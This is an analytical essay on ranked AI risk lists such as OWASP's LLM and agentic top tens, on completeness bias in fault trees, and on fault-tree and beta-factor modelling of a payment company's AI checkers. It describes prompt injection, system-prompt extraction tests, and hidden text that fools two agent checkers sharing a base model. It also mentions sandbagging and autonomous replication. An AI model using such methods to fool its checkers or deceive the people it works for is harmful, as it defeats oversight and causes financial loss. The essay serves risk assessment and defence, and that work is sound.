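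Prompt injection has kept its name and ranked first in all three editions, but opinion about it has changed. Steve Wilson told ReversingLabs that when the list first came out, the community thought prompt injection was like SQL injection, an attack on databases that careful programmers can largely prevent. Wilson now considers it unavoidable. OWASP had already written in October 2023 that there was "no fool-proof prevention within the LLM", so some readers may have read the heading and missed the warning below it.

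A planned response can go out of date while the risk stays at the top of the list. A company that wrote "filter suspicious inputs" beside prompt injection in 2023 still lists the right risk, but OWASP's main advice in 2026 is to assume that attackers will fool the model and to limit what it can do when they succeed.

### New classes of system

In 2023, most applications built on language models were chat interfaces or single-step tools. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that by 2026, agents with memory, file access and the ability to carry out long tasks had become the norm.

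OWASP first tried to fit agents into its existing list. The 2023 edition had entries on excessive agency and insecure plugins, and OWASP expanded the entry on excessive agency for 2025. It then published a separate list for agents in December 2025. According to Invicti, OWASP now says that neither list is complete on its own.

OWASP published its agentic list thirteen months after its 2025 LLM list. Until then, a company following the LLM list exactly would have found no entry on insecure communication between agents, cascading failures or rogue agents. Widening the LLM list's entry on excessive agency would not have filled this gap, because that entry covers how much one application may do, and agents with modest permissions can still mislead each other.

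Adding a list for each new class of system keeps the old ones focused, but users then have to know which lists apply to them. Muhammad, Poll and Vranken also count OWASP top tens for mobile apps, programming interfaces and Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, in *Twenty Years of OWASP Top 10*. A company can also outgrow a list that is still current. The LLM list mostly covered the payment company's system until the company added its two checkers. The system then needed the agentic list too, but no new edition came out at that point to alert the company.

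### Revision intervals

OWASP revises its web application list much less often. Editions came out in 2003, 2004, 2007, 2010, 2013, 2017, 2021 and 2025, so recent gaps have been four years. Tanya Janca, a lead author, told Stack Overflow's *Making the OWASP Top Ten in the vibe code era* (2026) that the long wait "sucks" and that it happens because data is hard to get.

The data are also old by the time OWASP uses them. For the latest edition, it asked for test results going back to 2021. OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) explains that it can take years for researchers to find a new kind of weakness, work out how to test for it, and build the test into automated tools. OWASP therefore chooses only eight of the ten categories from data and chooses the other two from a survey of practitioners. Software supply chain failures had the fewest occurrences of any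 category in the test data but the highest average scores for exploitability and impact.

The web list has nevertheless moved less between editions than the LLM list. Nine of its 2021 categories have direct successors in 2025.

| List | Editions | Approximate gap | Entries in both | Pairs reversed | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM applications | 2023 to 2025 | 13 months | 8 | 10 of 28 | 0.29 |
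| LLM applications | 2025 to 2026 | 21 months | 10 | 12 of 45 | 0.47 |
| Web applications | 2021 to 2025 | 4 years | 9 | 6 of 36 | 0.67 |

With so few entries, one large move can change tau noticeably. OWASP changed its methods for the web list too, analysing about 30 types of weakness in 2017, almost 400 in 2021 and 589 in 2025. Still, one would expect such a difference between a mature technology and a new one. A two-year-old web list is probably a decent guide to the order of risks, but an LLM list of the same age is a rather poor one.

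### The case for stable lists

An unchanged entry may mean that people keep making the same mistake. Security Innovation's *What's Old with the OWASP Top 10* matches several entries on the 2003 web list, including broken authentication and unvalidated input (which became injection), to their successors on the 2021 list. Dropping these entries just to make the list look new would not have helped anyone.

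Broad categories explain part of this stability. NVISO counts 12 categories added to the web list since 2003 and only 7 removed, none since 2017, so OWASP has had to make room by merging categories. In 2021 it added a separate entry for server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send requests on the attacker's behalf, and in 2025 it merged that entry into broken access control. A category that keeps absorbing others is unlikely to leave the list. Muhammad and colleagues ask whether this shift from specific entries to generic ones makes the list worse at raising awareness and harder to act on.

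Vulnerability records give better evidence of lasting weaknesses because they do not depend on OWASP's categories. *A Historical and Statistical Study of the Software Vulnerability Landscape* (2021) found that the characteristics of published vulnerabilities changed very little from 2005 to 2019. *CVE Breadcrumbs* (2025) summarises a separate study of the ten worst weakness types from 2011 to 2020, in which injection and memory errors dominated and SQL injection consistently ranked first. Both periods ended before companies began building on language models, so these findings support a slow revision schedule for web software much more than for AI agents.

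Even on the web, a trend can depend on the measure. Injection fell from third to fifth on OWASP's list between 2021 and 2025, but two forms of it, cross-site scripting and SQL injection, top MITRE's CWE Top 25 for 2025. Muhammad and colleagues point out that OWASP counts the share of applications with a weakness, while MITRE's ranking depends on the number of vulnerabilities. Injection seems to be declining by the first measure but not the second.

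Frequent revision also makes it hard for a company to tell whether it is improving. Suppose testers in 2025 got the drafting agent to reveal its system prompt in 20 of 100 attempts. In 2026 they switch to tests for hidden context exposure, which also cover tool descriptions and policy text, and succeed in 24 of 100, which makes the agent look worse. If they also repeated the original 100 attempts and succeeded only 8 times, they would know that the agent had improved and the test had become harder. Running the old and new tests side by side for one cycle takes little extra work and keeps the results comparable.

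### Categories tracked by frontier developers

Companies that build the most capable models keep short lists of the dangerous capabilities they test for. These lists are not ranked, but a company that removes a capability from its list may stop testing for it and drop the related safeguards altogether, so a removal can matter more than a move from fifth to tenth on a ranked list.

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, tracked cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company would address it through limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, investigations of misuse, and its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave.

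In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI also created "research categories" for capabilities that "could pose risks of severe harm" but do not yet meet the criteria for tracking. These included sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) and autonomous replication, but not persuasion. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a post on the LessWrong forum, accepted that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but objected that this didn't excuse OpenAI from studying it.

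By contrast, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, to cover models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Two leading developers thus made nearly opposite changes within half a year. They were building similar technology and could read the same research, so a change in the risk itself is very unlikely to explain both decisions.

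The two categories aren't identical, and the disagreement is partly about which tool suits the problem. OpenAI may be right that the harm depends heavily on how people use a model, and usage rules and investigations can catch a political campaign that misuses a chatbot. But these tools mostly work after release. Because persuasion is neither a tracked category nor a research category, the framework sets no persuasion threshold that would require stronger safeguards before a release, and it doesn't commit OpenAI to working out what that threshold should be.

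The scope of testing can shrink even when the categories stay the same, so a reader who compares only category names can miss the change. Fortune (2025) reported criticism from Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, that the revised framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (models trained further for a particular purpose).

The framework was still guiding decisions in August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, based on tests from the previous few days, the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model. Tracking a category can therefore lead to a very quick response, but only for listed capabilities.

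A category removed from a list can be restored later. OWASP dropped security misconfiguration from its web list in 2007, brought it back in 2010, and ranked it second in 2025. A developer could make such reversals easier by publishing, each time it removes a category, what evidence would lead it to restore that category.

### Expiry dates, pinned versions and triggers

An expiry date forces somebody to look at a list again. Drafts at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, expire after about six months unless someone updates them. A company could do the same for each row of its risk register, so that a likelihood nobody has confirmed for a year reverts to "unknown" instead of looking like a current estimate.

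How often a list should be revised depends on how fast the technology changes. If new risks appear at random times, the average delay before the next revision is half the interval between revisions. The delay averages two years for a list revised every four years, and six months for an annual list, plus the time it takes to collect data. Expiry dates don't guarantee a good review, though. A manager who has one afternoon to review 60 expired rows will probably renew them all unchanged.

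For 2026, OWASP replaced the links in each entry with a single appendix that maps the ten risks to nine other frameworks and states which version of each it used. Invicti welcomes this because the references won't shift when a framework changes. For the same reason, the payment company should write "LLM07:2025" in its register rather than "LLM07".

A mapping pinned to one version of a list can go out of date. MITRE tied one view of its weakness catalogue to "2025 RC1", a release candidate of OWASP's web list, published for comment before the final version. Readers can see from the label exactly what MITRE mapped, but they still have to check whether the final edition differs. Pinning preserves what an entry meant, but a company also needs an expiry date to prompt it to check whether that meaning is still useful.

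Revision can also follow an incident, and simple arithmetic shows why waiting for the annual review may be a mistake. For the payment company, the yearly chance of a successful fraud is 0.5% if its checkers err independently and 5% if they always miss the same drafts. Suppose it puts the chance of such a shared blind spot at 10%. If a fraudster then succeeds within the year, that chance becomes

(0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.005) = 53%.

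One incident makes the shared blind spot more likely than not. A year without an incident lowers its probability only from 10% to 9.6%, because such years are common whether or not the blind spot exists. The company should revise the row promptly after a fraud, but treat a clean record as only weak evidence that the blind spot is absent.

Triggers work only for incidents that somebody notices. The company might learn of the "confirmed" payment only weeks later, when the real supplier asked for its money. Triggers can also lead reviewers to give the latest incident too much weight. Both problems are reasons to keep a regular review as well. If triggers caught 60% of new risks within a month, and the others waited an average of six months for an annual review, the average delay would be at most 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 6 = 3 months.

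For a small system, changes to the system are probably the best triggers for review. The payment company knows when it adds an agent, switches base models or gives a model another tool, and it can reopen the affected rows before the change goes live. It may have less control over a rented base model, which the vendor can update. The company should ask for a fixed version, or at least notice of updates, so that it can rerun its tests before relying on the old scores.

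## Do practitioners treat lists as complete?

People who use a ranked risk list can give too little thought or money to whatever it leaves out, as if it named every risk, even though few of them would say that it does. Psychologists found evidence of this in the 1970s, when they asked people why cars fail to start.

### The missing branches

In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice what is missing from a fault tree. Their tree was a simple chart with six main branches, such as the battery and the ignition system, and a seventh for "all other problems". College students imagined 100 trips delayed by a car that wouldn't start, and estimated how many of the delays each branch caused. One group saw the full chart, and two other groups each saw a version without three of the six main branches.

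Students with a shortened chart should have counted the missing causes under "all other problems". The same psychologists give the figures for one version in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980). Students with the full chart put 7.8 of every 100 delays under "other", and 39 under the three branches that this version left out (the starting system, the ignition system and mischief). With the shortened chart, the figure for "other" should therefore have risen sixfold to 46.8, but it only doubled, to roughly 16. Students assigned the remaining 31 or so to the battery, the fuel system and other engine problems, which were still on the chart.

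The instructions had warned every student that the main branches "probably don't cover all possibilities". The warning clearly wasn't enough.

A second study repeated the result and also found that people with a shortened chart thought a car was less likely to fail to start. A risk register with missing rows may therefore send money to the wrong risks and also make the whole system look safer.

The researchers repeated the experiment with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average, and found them almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students had been.

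The experiment doesn't show how often ignition trouble stops a car. The figure of 46.8 used as the correct answer came from other students, who may have overestimated ignition trouble because they saw it on the chart. This is quite plausible, because people judged that one set of problems caused about 30% more failures when the researchers presented it as two branches instead of one. Splitting a category pushes it down a ranking based on counts, but seems to increase its total share when people estimate.

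People can give too little weight to risks missing from a list, or too much to risks that someone has named in detail. Slovic and colleagues describe how the second error can frustrate an engineer who wants to reassure the public about nuclear waste. The engineer lists every way radioactivity could escape and explains why each is improbable, but the audience leaves worried that so many things could go wrong.

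The amount of detail under each branch mattered much less. From a bare heading, people could estimate how troublesome the branch would look with its causes filled in. The harm comes from leaving a risk off the list entirely, and this result suggests that a one-line entry can provide most of the benefit of a long one.

Suppose the payment company divides a testing budget of $100,000 according to each risk's estimated share of losses, and the risks missing from its register should receive $46,800. If its managers judged like the students, they would set aside about $16,000 for "everything else". But the register has no such row, so they would probably set aside nothing.

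### Why "everything else" gets too little

Slovic and colleagues attribute the result to availability, the tendency to judge something likely when examples come easily to mind. A heading such as "ignition system" brings examples to mind, but "all other problems" brings up hardly any.

Availability also affects people who deal with real hazards. Slovic and colleagues cite a 1962 study by Robert Kates of people living on flood plains, where recent floods seemed to set an upper limit on the losses that managers thought they should worry about. A company that builds its register from past incidents could easily make the same mistake and treat its worst loss so far as the worst possible.

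*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested availability against two other explanations for the car experiment. One is ambiguity about where a cause belongs. A student who thinks of a faulty ignition switch but sees no ignition branch might reasonably file it under the battery. The other is credibility. People may trust that whoever drew the chart included everything important, in which case a small figure for "other" is a sensible inference.

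Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the chart's cover story was. To measure availability and ambiguity separately, they had people think of causes in one task and sort causes into categories in another. Availability was a broad problem, and ambiguity made it worse where the categories were unclear. Credibility explained none of the underestimation, even though people had clear ideas about what a credible chart should look like.

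Credibility is the only one of the three explanations in which people believe the list is complete. If it plays no part, people neglect missing risks because they don't think of them, and telling them the list is incomplete won't help much. The result may not carry over fully to public lists, because a manager might well trust that the many experts behind an OWASP list would have caught anything serious, whereas a chart in an experiment has no reputation.

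In 1988, Laurette Dubé-Rioux and J. Edward Russo found the bias among hospitality managers. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) gave more reason to think expertise helps than the experiment with the mechanics did. People who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, though they still didn't adjust fully for the missing branches.

The same paper suggests that having people think of more causes before they estimate may not solve this problem. People who had to come up with many reasons for a failure gave "all other problems" a smaller share than people who had to come up with only a few. This is probably because finding many reasons is hard, and people take the difficulty as a sign that few are left. Further experiments suggested that this happens mainly to people who know little about the subject. People who knew more relied more on the causes they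 recalled and less on how easily they recalled them.

The payment company should therefore ask people who know the work, such as its head of accounts payable, for two or three missing risks instead of twenty, and give each answer its own row. Even if this doesn't improve anyone's estimate of "everything else", the new rows will make that category smaller.

### From awareness document to standard

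OWASP calls its web list "primarily an awareness document", but adds that this "has not stopped organizations" from using it as a de facto industry standard since 2003. Its guidance covers eleven possible uses and gives the list an unqualified yes only for awareness. OWASP considers the list "entry level" for training and suggests using it "occasionally" for design, unit testing, integration testing and securing the supply chain. It considers the list a "bare minimum" for the other five uses, which include coding standards and peer review checklists.

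Organisations that use the list as a standard have some basis for doing so. According to NVISO, OWASP originally presented the top ten as vulnerabilities that "require immediate remediation" and told security professionals to include them in their reviews, which is close to how a standard works. OWASP has since broadened the categories and stopped claiming that anyone can test against them, but many users still seem to treat the list as a standard.

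Some testers rely heavily on the list. Gisela Hinojosa of Cobalt Labs, quoted in *OWASP Top 10 tackles supply chain risk*, wrote "I live and breathe this list" and said the company uses it to build test methods.

This kind of use is weak evidence that a company believes the list is complete. The company might know that other risks exist but test against only the ten entries because a customer asked for it, or because the standard that OWASP recommends instead has hundreds of requirements. Whatever the reason, risks outside the list go untested, so the practice matters more for safety than what the company believes. Nobody seems to have counted how many organisations stop at the ten entries and how many use them as a first step, and OWASP's remark doesn't settle this.

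### Famous flaws and obscure ones

If lists direct attention, people should be better at finding the problems that lists have made famous. An experiment with 146 participants, most of them software professionals, fits this idea. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked each participant to review code for managing employees' holidays, without mentioning security. The researchers had planted one of two flaws in it. Both arose because the program didn't check what a user typed in, and the same basic precaution would have prevented either.

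One flaw was SQL injection, in which an attacker types in text that the database treats as a command. It appears in textbooks and has been on OWASP's web list for two decades. The other let a user gain by entering a negative number where only a positive one made sense.

| | SQL injection | Negative number |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 80 | 66 |
| Found it at first | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found it after a warning | 13 | 7 |
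| Never found it | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

The paper describes SQL injection as seven times more likely to be found than the negative number flaw, but seven is roughly the ratio of the odds, which were 52 to 28 and 14 to 52. Reviewers found SQL injection 65% of the time and the negative number flaw 21% of the time, so they were about three times as likely to find SQL injection.

Reviewers who had missed the flaw learned from the warning that the code contained a vulnerability, but not what kind. Nearly half of those who had missed SQL injection then found it, compared with about one in eight of those who had missed the negative-number flaw. Most of the first group seem to have known what SQL injection looked like but hadn't been looking for it. Being alert wasn't enough to find the more obscure negative-number flaw. Eight people who never found it mistook an ordinary bug, which the researchers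 had also planted, for the vulnerability.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of lists, because the researchers varied the flaw and every reviewer could already have seen OWASP's list. SQL injection is also well known from textbooks and jokes, and it leaves a recognisable pattern in the code. At least one reviewer did credit the list, saying that because SQL injection was still very high on it, any database command was a reason to consider the possibility. To measure the list's effect, researchers would have to give it to some reviewers and withhold it from others.

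The result also suggests that reviewers can miss flaws that fall under a broad category. An entry for "improper input validation" technically covers both flaws, but reviewers who think of SQL injection when they read it may still miss the negative number.

### Reviews with and without a checklist

A second experiment came closer to testing lists directly. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) planted two flaws in code for registering users on a website. The program wrote the user's unencrypted password to a log file when a database error occurred. It also protected passwords with MD5, a method experts have long considered unsafe. The researchers randomly assigned 150 participants to four groups. One group received no instructions about security, and the other three were told to look for security problems. Two of those three also had a checklist based on the one in OWASP's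 code review guide. The researchers had cut the original from 78 items to 22 for one group and to the seven most relevant for the other.

| Group | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No security instructions | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Security instructions | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Instructions and 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Instructions and 7-item checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

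Asking people to think about security greatly improved detection of the flaws. Adding a checklist made no significant difference, even though both checklists had items that pointed to both flaws. However, with about 40 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. For MD5, the results are compatible with the short checklist raising detection by 20 percentage points.

The reviewers' comments suggest why the checklists didn't do more. Some people ignored them or read them only after finishing the review. Others lacked the knowledge to use them. An item can remind a reviewer to check that the program protects passwords with a safe method, but one participant judged MD5, which is unsafe for passwords, to be a good choice. Of the 76 people with a checklist, 32 found it helpful, and ten reported that they could have found the flaws without it.

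Both checklists covered every planted flaw, so the experiment can't show whether lists make people miss flaws that aren't on them. It does weaken one argument for using lists in reviews, since a company may get much of the benefit from a one-sentence instruction.

Other research is more favorable to checklists. Braz and colleagues cite a study with undergraduates in which checklists helped people find more defects and halved the number of false alarms, although several similar studies found no difference. They also cite an analysis of OWASP's checklist and vulnerability reports from outside hackers, who were almost three times as likely to find a new vulnerability if the developers hadn't followed the checklist when writing the code. Developers who follow checklists may be more careful anyway, so the checklist doesn't necessarily explain the whole difference.

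### Threat catalogues in air traffic control

The most favourable evidence comes from air traffic management, where analysts use catalogues of threats and of the security measures that counter them. In *The role of catalogues of threats and security controls*, De Gramatica, Labunets and colleagues (2015) compared professionals who had no security expertise but used a catalogue with security experts who worked without one. They reported that the two groups identified threats and measures of the same quality. If this is right, a good list can substitute for expertise, which would be very useful to a company without a security team.

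In *A new, evidence-based, theory for knowledge reuse in security risk analysis*, Labunets, Massacci and colleagues (2023) later analysed what appears to be the same experiment and reached a more cautious conclusion. Fifteen professionals from Italian air traffic companies assessed a plan to run airport control towers remotely, using cameras instead of windows. Some had a specialised catalogue with 32 threats on 155 pages, others had a general one from the German government with 621 threats on about 2,500 pages, and five had neither. Independent experts rated everyone's work from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent).

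| Group | People | Average for threats | Average for security measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security knowledge and a catalogue | 4 | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| Security knowledge, no catalogue | 5 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Catalogue, no security knowledge | 6 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The difference of 0.3 between the last two groups was not statistically significant, but with eleven people that means very little. The data also couldn't rule out a true difference larger than 0.7, which the researchers needed to do to show that the groups were about equally good. Labunets and colleagues therefore call the comparison inconclusive.

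The clearer result is that people with security knowledge did significantly better, in the statistical sense, and by a wide margin, with a catalogue than without one. But this result comes from only nine people, and the term "experts" overstates their experience, since only three participants in the whole experiment had ever worked on risk assessments, none for more than two years. With that caveat, the catalogue seems to have added to what people knew more than it replaced missing knowledge.

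In an experiment with 18 master's students who knew nothing about air traffic control, neither of the two catalogues clearly outperformed the other. Every student had one of them, so the experiment can't show whether a complete beginner does better with a catalogue than without one. A very long catalogue may also be hard to use. One professional who worked without a catalogue saw neighbours get lost in the pages of the general one and return to the same two or three items.

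The ratings measured how well the threats fitted the scenario, so the study doesn't show how many threats each person missed. Labunets, whose doctoral thesis describes the experiments in more detail, explains that counting threats would have been meaningless because anyone could copy them from a catalogue. But one evaluator praised the best submission as the only one to mention a threat specific to air traffic, the loss of safe separation between aircraft. If the evaluator is right, 14 of the 15 professionals did not mention this threat, even though air traffic control exists to prevent it.

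### What users say they believe

Before these experiments, Labunets and colleagues ran focus groups with 20 air traffic experts, who had worked for 17.5 years on average. Several preferred to rely on their own knowledge before consulting a catalogue. Another wanted people to start with a comprehensive catalogue and then add other threats.

Consulting the list after brainstorming protects an analyst's first ideas from its influence. But one of the experts wanted to use the catalogue at that stage to verify "that all controls have been identified", which it can do only if it is complete. An analyst who starts from a list and expects to add to it depends less on its completeness than one who uses it to decide when to stop.

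Those experts were discussing conventional security catalogues. No published survey seems to have asked users of OWASP's AI lists, or of any other ranked list of AI risks, whether they think the list is complete. The closest is the survey by Shah and colleagues, in which most developers recognised faults they had encountered in the categories. But those categories weren't a ranked risk list, and the developers couldn't report faults they had never noticed.

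Without such a survey, the other evidence doesn't establish that practitioners believe the lists are complete. The students with shortened charts neglected missing causes even after reading that the chart was probably incomplete, and companies can adopt a top ten as a standard for purely commercial reasons. Asking practitioners "Is this list complete?" wouldn't be very informative, because almost everyone would presumably say no. It would be better to ask them what share of next year's serious incidents will fall outside the ten entries, and compare their answers with what happens.

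An experiment on behaviour would be even more useful. Researchers could ask two groups of reviewers to look for risks in the same AI system, give only one group a top-ten list, and plant, say, ten problems that are on the list and ten that are not. Reviewers without the list might find five of the listed problems and three of the others, while those with it might find six and one. The list would then have helped reviewers find more of the listed problems but fewer problems overall, seven instead of eight.

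The payment company could try a small version with its own staff, giving the list to only some of them. It could plant two problems in a copy of its agents' instructions. One could be an agent with far more permissions than it needs, which a reader of OWASP's lists should recognise. The other could be a label like "confirmed" that two agents interpret differently. If staff with the list nearly always found the first problem and hardly ever the second, while staff without it found both about equally often, the company would have good reason to hand out the list only after people had looked for themselves.

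## Fault trees and shared causes

Unlike a ranked list, a fault tree shows which risks have to happen together before anyone loses money. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the method's first large-scale use to the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 US government report on accidents at nuclear power plants.

### A tree for the payment company

The analyst first names the unwanted outcome, called the top event. The next step is to ask what could directly bring it about, and to repeat the question for each answer until only basic events remain, meaning causes that need no further breakdown. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes of which any one is enough. For the payment company, a small tree might look like this:

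- The company pays a fraudster (OR)
  - A fraudster with a stolen password redirects an approved payment
  - A fake invoice gets through (AND)
    - The drafting agent drafts a payment from a fake invoice
    - No checker objects (OR)
      - Both checkers approve (AND)
        - The first checker misses the fraud
        - The second checker misses the fraud
      - Both checkers are silent and the money still goes out (AND)
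        - Neither checker can read the attached scan
        - The payment software treats silence as approval

A cut set is a combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event. It is minimal if the top event would not follow without every event in it. To find the minimal cut sets, the analyst works down from the top and replaces each gate with its inputs. An OR gate splits one combination into several, while an AND gate adds its inputs to the same combination. The analyst then deletes any combination that contains the whole of another. This tree has three minimal cut sets:

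| Minimal cut set | Number of events |
|---|---|
| Stolen password | 1 |
| Bad draft, first checker misses it, second checker misses it | 3 |
| Bad draft, unreadable scan, silence counts as approval | 3 |

A risk register could list all six basic events without showing that a miss by the first checker does no harm while the second is working, or that a stolen password is enough by itself.

The cut sets also help the company choose fixes, because preventing any one event in a cut set blocks that route. The silence rule is a design decision, so the company can easily remove it. Better drafting would help with two of the three routes. A phone call to the supplier just before the money leaves would help with all three, because each route would then also require the call to fail.

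### Adding a shared cause

Now add the hidden line of text that convinces the agents' shared base model that a fraudster's account is genuine. In the tree, each agent can then fail either for its own reasons or because of the hidden text. Writing D for a bad draft, C₁ and C₂ for the two misses and M for the hidden text, with + for OR and multiplication for AND, this gives

(D + M)(C₁ + M)(C₂ + M) = M + D·C₁·C₂.

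All three brackets are true if M occurs or if all three agents fail separately. The tree therefore gains a cut set containing only M, and the two checkers offer no protection against it.

The analyst can draw M only if somebody has thought of it. For shared causes that nobody has identified, engineers use a cruder method.

### The beta-factor model

Suppose the company improves its checkers so that each misses 1% of bad drafts instead of 10%. If their misses are independent, a bad draft gets past both 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of the time.

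The beta-factor model assumes instead that a fraction β of each checker's failures comes from a common cause that defeats both, and that the rest are independent. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) credits the model to Fleming and calls it the default in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers the safety of electronic systems. If each checker fails with probability q, the chance that both fail is approximately

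βq + ((1 − β)q)².

With β at 0.1, both checkers miss 0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.108% of bad drafts, about eleven times the rate for independent checkers. The common cause alone makes both miss 0.1%, so eliminating every independent miss would only lower the rate to 0.1%.

| β | Both checkers miss | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010% | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.020% | 2 times |
| 0.05 | 0.059% | 6 times |
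| 0.1 | 0.108% | 11 times |
| 0.2 | 0.206% | 21 times |
| 0.5 | 0.503% | 50 times |

Assuming independence underestimates the joint miss rate by a larger factor when the checkers are good. With β at 0.1, two checkers that each miss 10% of bad drafts would both miss 1.8% of them, nearly twice the 1% predicted by assuming independence. If each missed only 0.1%, the true joint rate would be about 100 times the prediction. A company that buys better checkers may therefore reduce its risk but underestimate the remaining risk by a larger factor.

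Unreadable scans are another route in the tree. If neither checker can read the scan in 0.5% of bad drafts, the silence rule lets all of those drafts through. That rate is 50 times the rate at which independent checkers would both miss a fraud, and nearly five times the rate with β at 0.1.

*Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* gives typical values of β of about 1% to 10% for well-designed redundant equipment, and higher values for components that share their environment, design or maintenance. Two checkers built on the same base model share most of their design, and measurements show correlations between different models' errors. Both are reasons not to use the hardware figures for AI checkers.

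### Agreement rates are not beta factors

On the HELM leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. This rate is not an estimate of β, because it covers only cases in which both models failed, whereas β is a share of all of one checker's failures, including those the other checker catches.

The payment company's checkers can only approve or object, so two checkers that are wrong about the same payment always agree. Their agreement rate when wrong is therefore 100%, even if they fail independently. Using that rate as β would then put the joint failure rate at 1%, a hundred times too high.

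The company could estimate β by counting the fake invoices that both checkers miss. If it tested 10,000 fakes and each checker missed 100, including 11 that both missed, β would be about 0.1. Independent checkers would share only one miss on average. A test with 300 fakes would be much less informative, because even if β were 0.5, there would be a 22% chance that none got past both checkers. Tunctürk and colleagues suggest estimating the shared fraction from how agents disagree on new cases, but they had to assume it in their own study.

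### The software that combines the answers

That study also shows that a lot can depend on the component that combines the agents' answers. Tunctürk and colleagues had three different models read hazard statements for nine chemicals, and kept each statement that a majority reported. The best model never failed in 90 runs, the middle one failed in 7 of 87, and the weakest failed in 30 of 90. The majority vote failed once in 90 runs, so it protected against the weakest model but wasn't clearly better than using the best one alone.

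If the voting software fails with probability v, and the agents produce a losing vote with probability J, the whole system fails with probability

v + (1 − v)J.

Adding agents can reduce J, but the total cannot fall below v. In the researchers' calculations, the system failure rate was 3.5% to 6.1% with a perfect voter and 8.3% to 10.8% with a voter that failed 5% of the time. Changing the shared fraction from 0 to 1 had a much smaller effect, raising the upper figure from 6.1% to 7.1%. Their version of the beta-factor model applies this fraction to the best agent's failure rate, which was already very low.

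The payment company's tree has no event for software that releases a payment after a checker has objected. Adding one creates another cut set, consisting of a bad draft and an ignored objection. If the software ignored 0.1% of objections, it would let through about as many frauds as the checkers miss together when β is 0.1.

Tunctürk and colleagues' probability model did not include the vote's fallback rule, which requires two models to agree when the third model's answer is missing. The vote's only failure came under this rule, after a server error removed one model's answer and one of the other two left out a statement.

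### Missing causes, loops and changing rates

The analyst has to choose the top event before drawing a fault tree. A tree for "the company pays a fraudster" does not cover an agent that emails a supplier's contract to a stranger, or checkers that block so many genuine invoices that suppliers stop delivering. Each of these failures needs its own tree. A ranked list is a sensible source of top events, but a company that uses one can still miss failures the list leaves out.

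Causes that nobody thinks of also stay out of the tree, and the experiments with shortened fault trees for cars suggest that reviewers won't notice they are missing. Real trees are much harder to check than the payment company's. The 126 trees in *JFTA-Bench* (2026), a dataset drawn from many fields, average 140 nodes each.

Working backwards can still reveal causes that a list of component faults would miss. An analyst who asks why the first checker might approve an unknown account will trace the approval to the label "confirmed", and will then have to ask when the drafting agent uses it. The answer could reveal that the label has two meanings, even though neither agent is faulty.

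An ordinary fault tree can't represent feedback loops, such as the one between false alarms and ever stricter checkers, because its branches only run from causes to effects. It also treats the probability of each basic event as fixed, but a fraudster who keeps failing by email may start stealing passwords, so better checkers could make another cut set more likely.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, makes a more basic objection to the numbers. Hardware parts fail at random, at rates engineers can measure, but software failures are systematic, meaning they have a definite cause and will recur until someone changes the design.

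A checker's failure rate of 1% therefore describes its performance on a particular mix of fakes. Suppose it misses 0.5% of crude fakes and 10.5% of skilful ones. If 5% of the fakes are skilful, it misses 1% overall. If fraudsters improve until half are skilful, it misses 5.5%, although the checker hasn't changed. A fraudster who finds a fake that works can also send it again. And when the company replaces the base model, the checker's old test results may no longer apply.

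Khlaaf concludes that fault trees are unsuitable for AI systems, partly because analysing parts one by one misses failures of the whole system. Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, agree that a full probabilistic analysis is impractical for systems built on language models, because it requires an exhaustive list of what can go wrong. But they include fault trees among the qualitative methods that smaller projects can use without much mathematics.

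Gutfraind and Bier's position seems better for the payment company. Khlaaf's objection is strongest against failure rates, and the company didn't need them to find its cut sets or to see that it should remove the silence rule.

### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates the likelihood of various chains of events and the harm each would do. The nuclear and aerospace industries have long used it, often with fault trees. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) extend it to systems that can develop new ways to fail. They compare modelling modern AI to modelling a control system "whose logic could spontaneously rewrite itself".

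Their method begins with a classification of hazards that helps assessors identify top events. It covers the AI system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, the tools and access that let it act, and the parts of society it could harm. For each item, assessors ask what could go wrong if it were as strong as it plausibly could be while everything else stayed the same. They can also examine pairs of items for dangers that neither would create alone. Wisakanto and colleagues say that listing every possible harm is impossible, so the classification guides the search but doesn't guarantee that it is complete.

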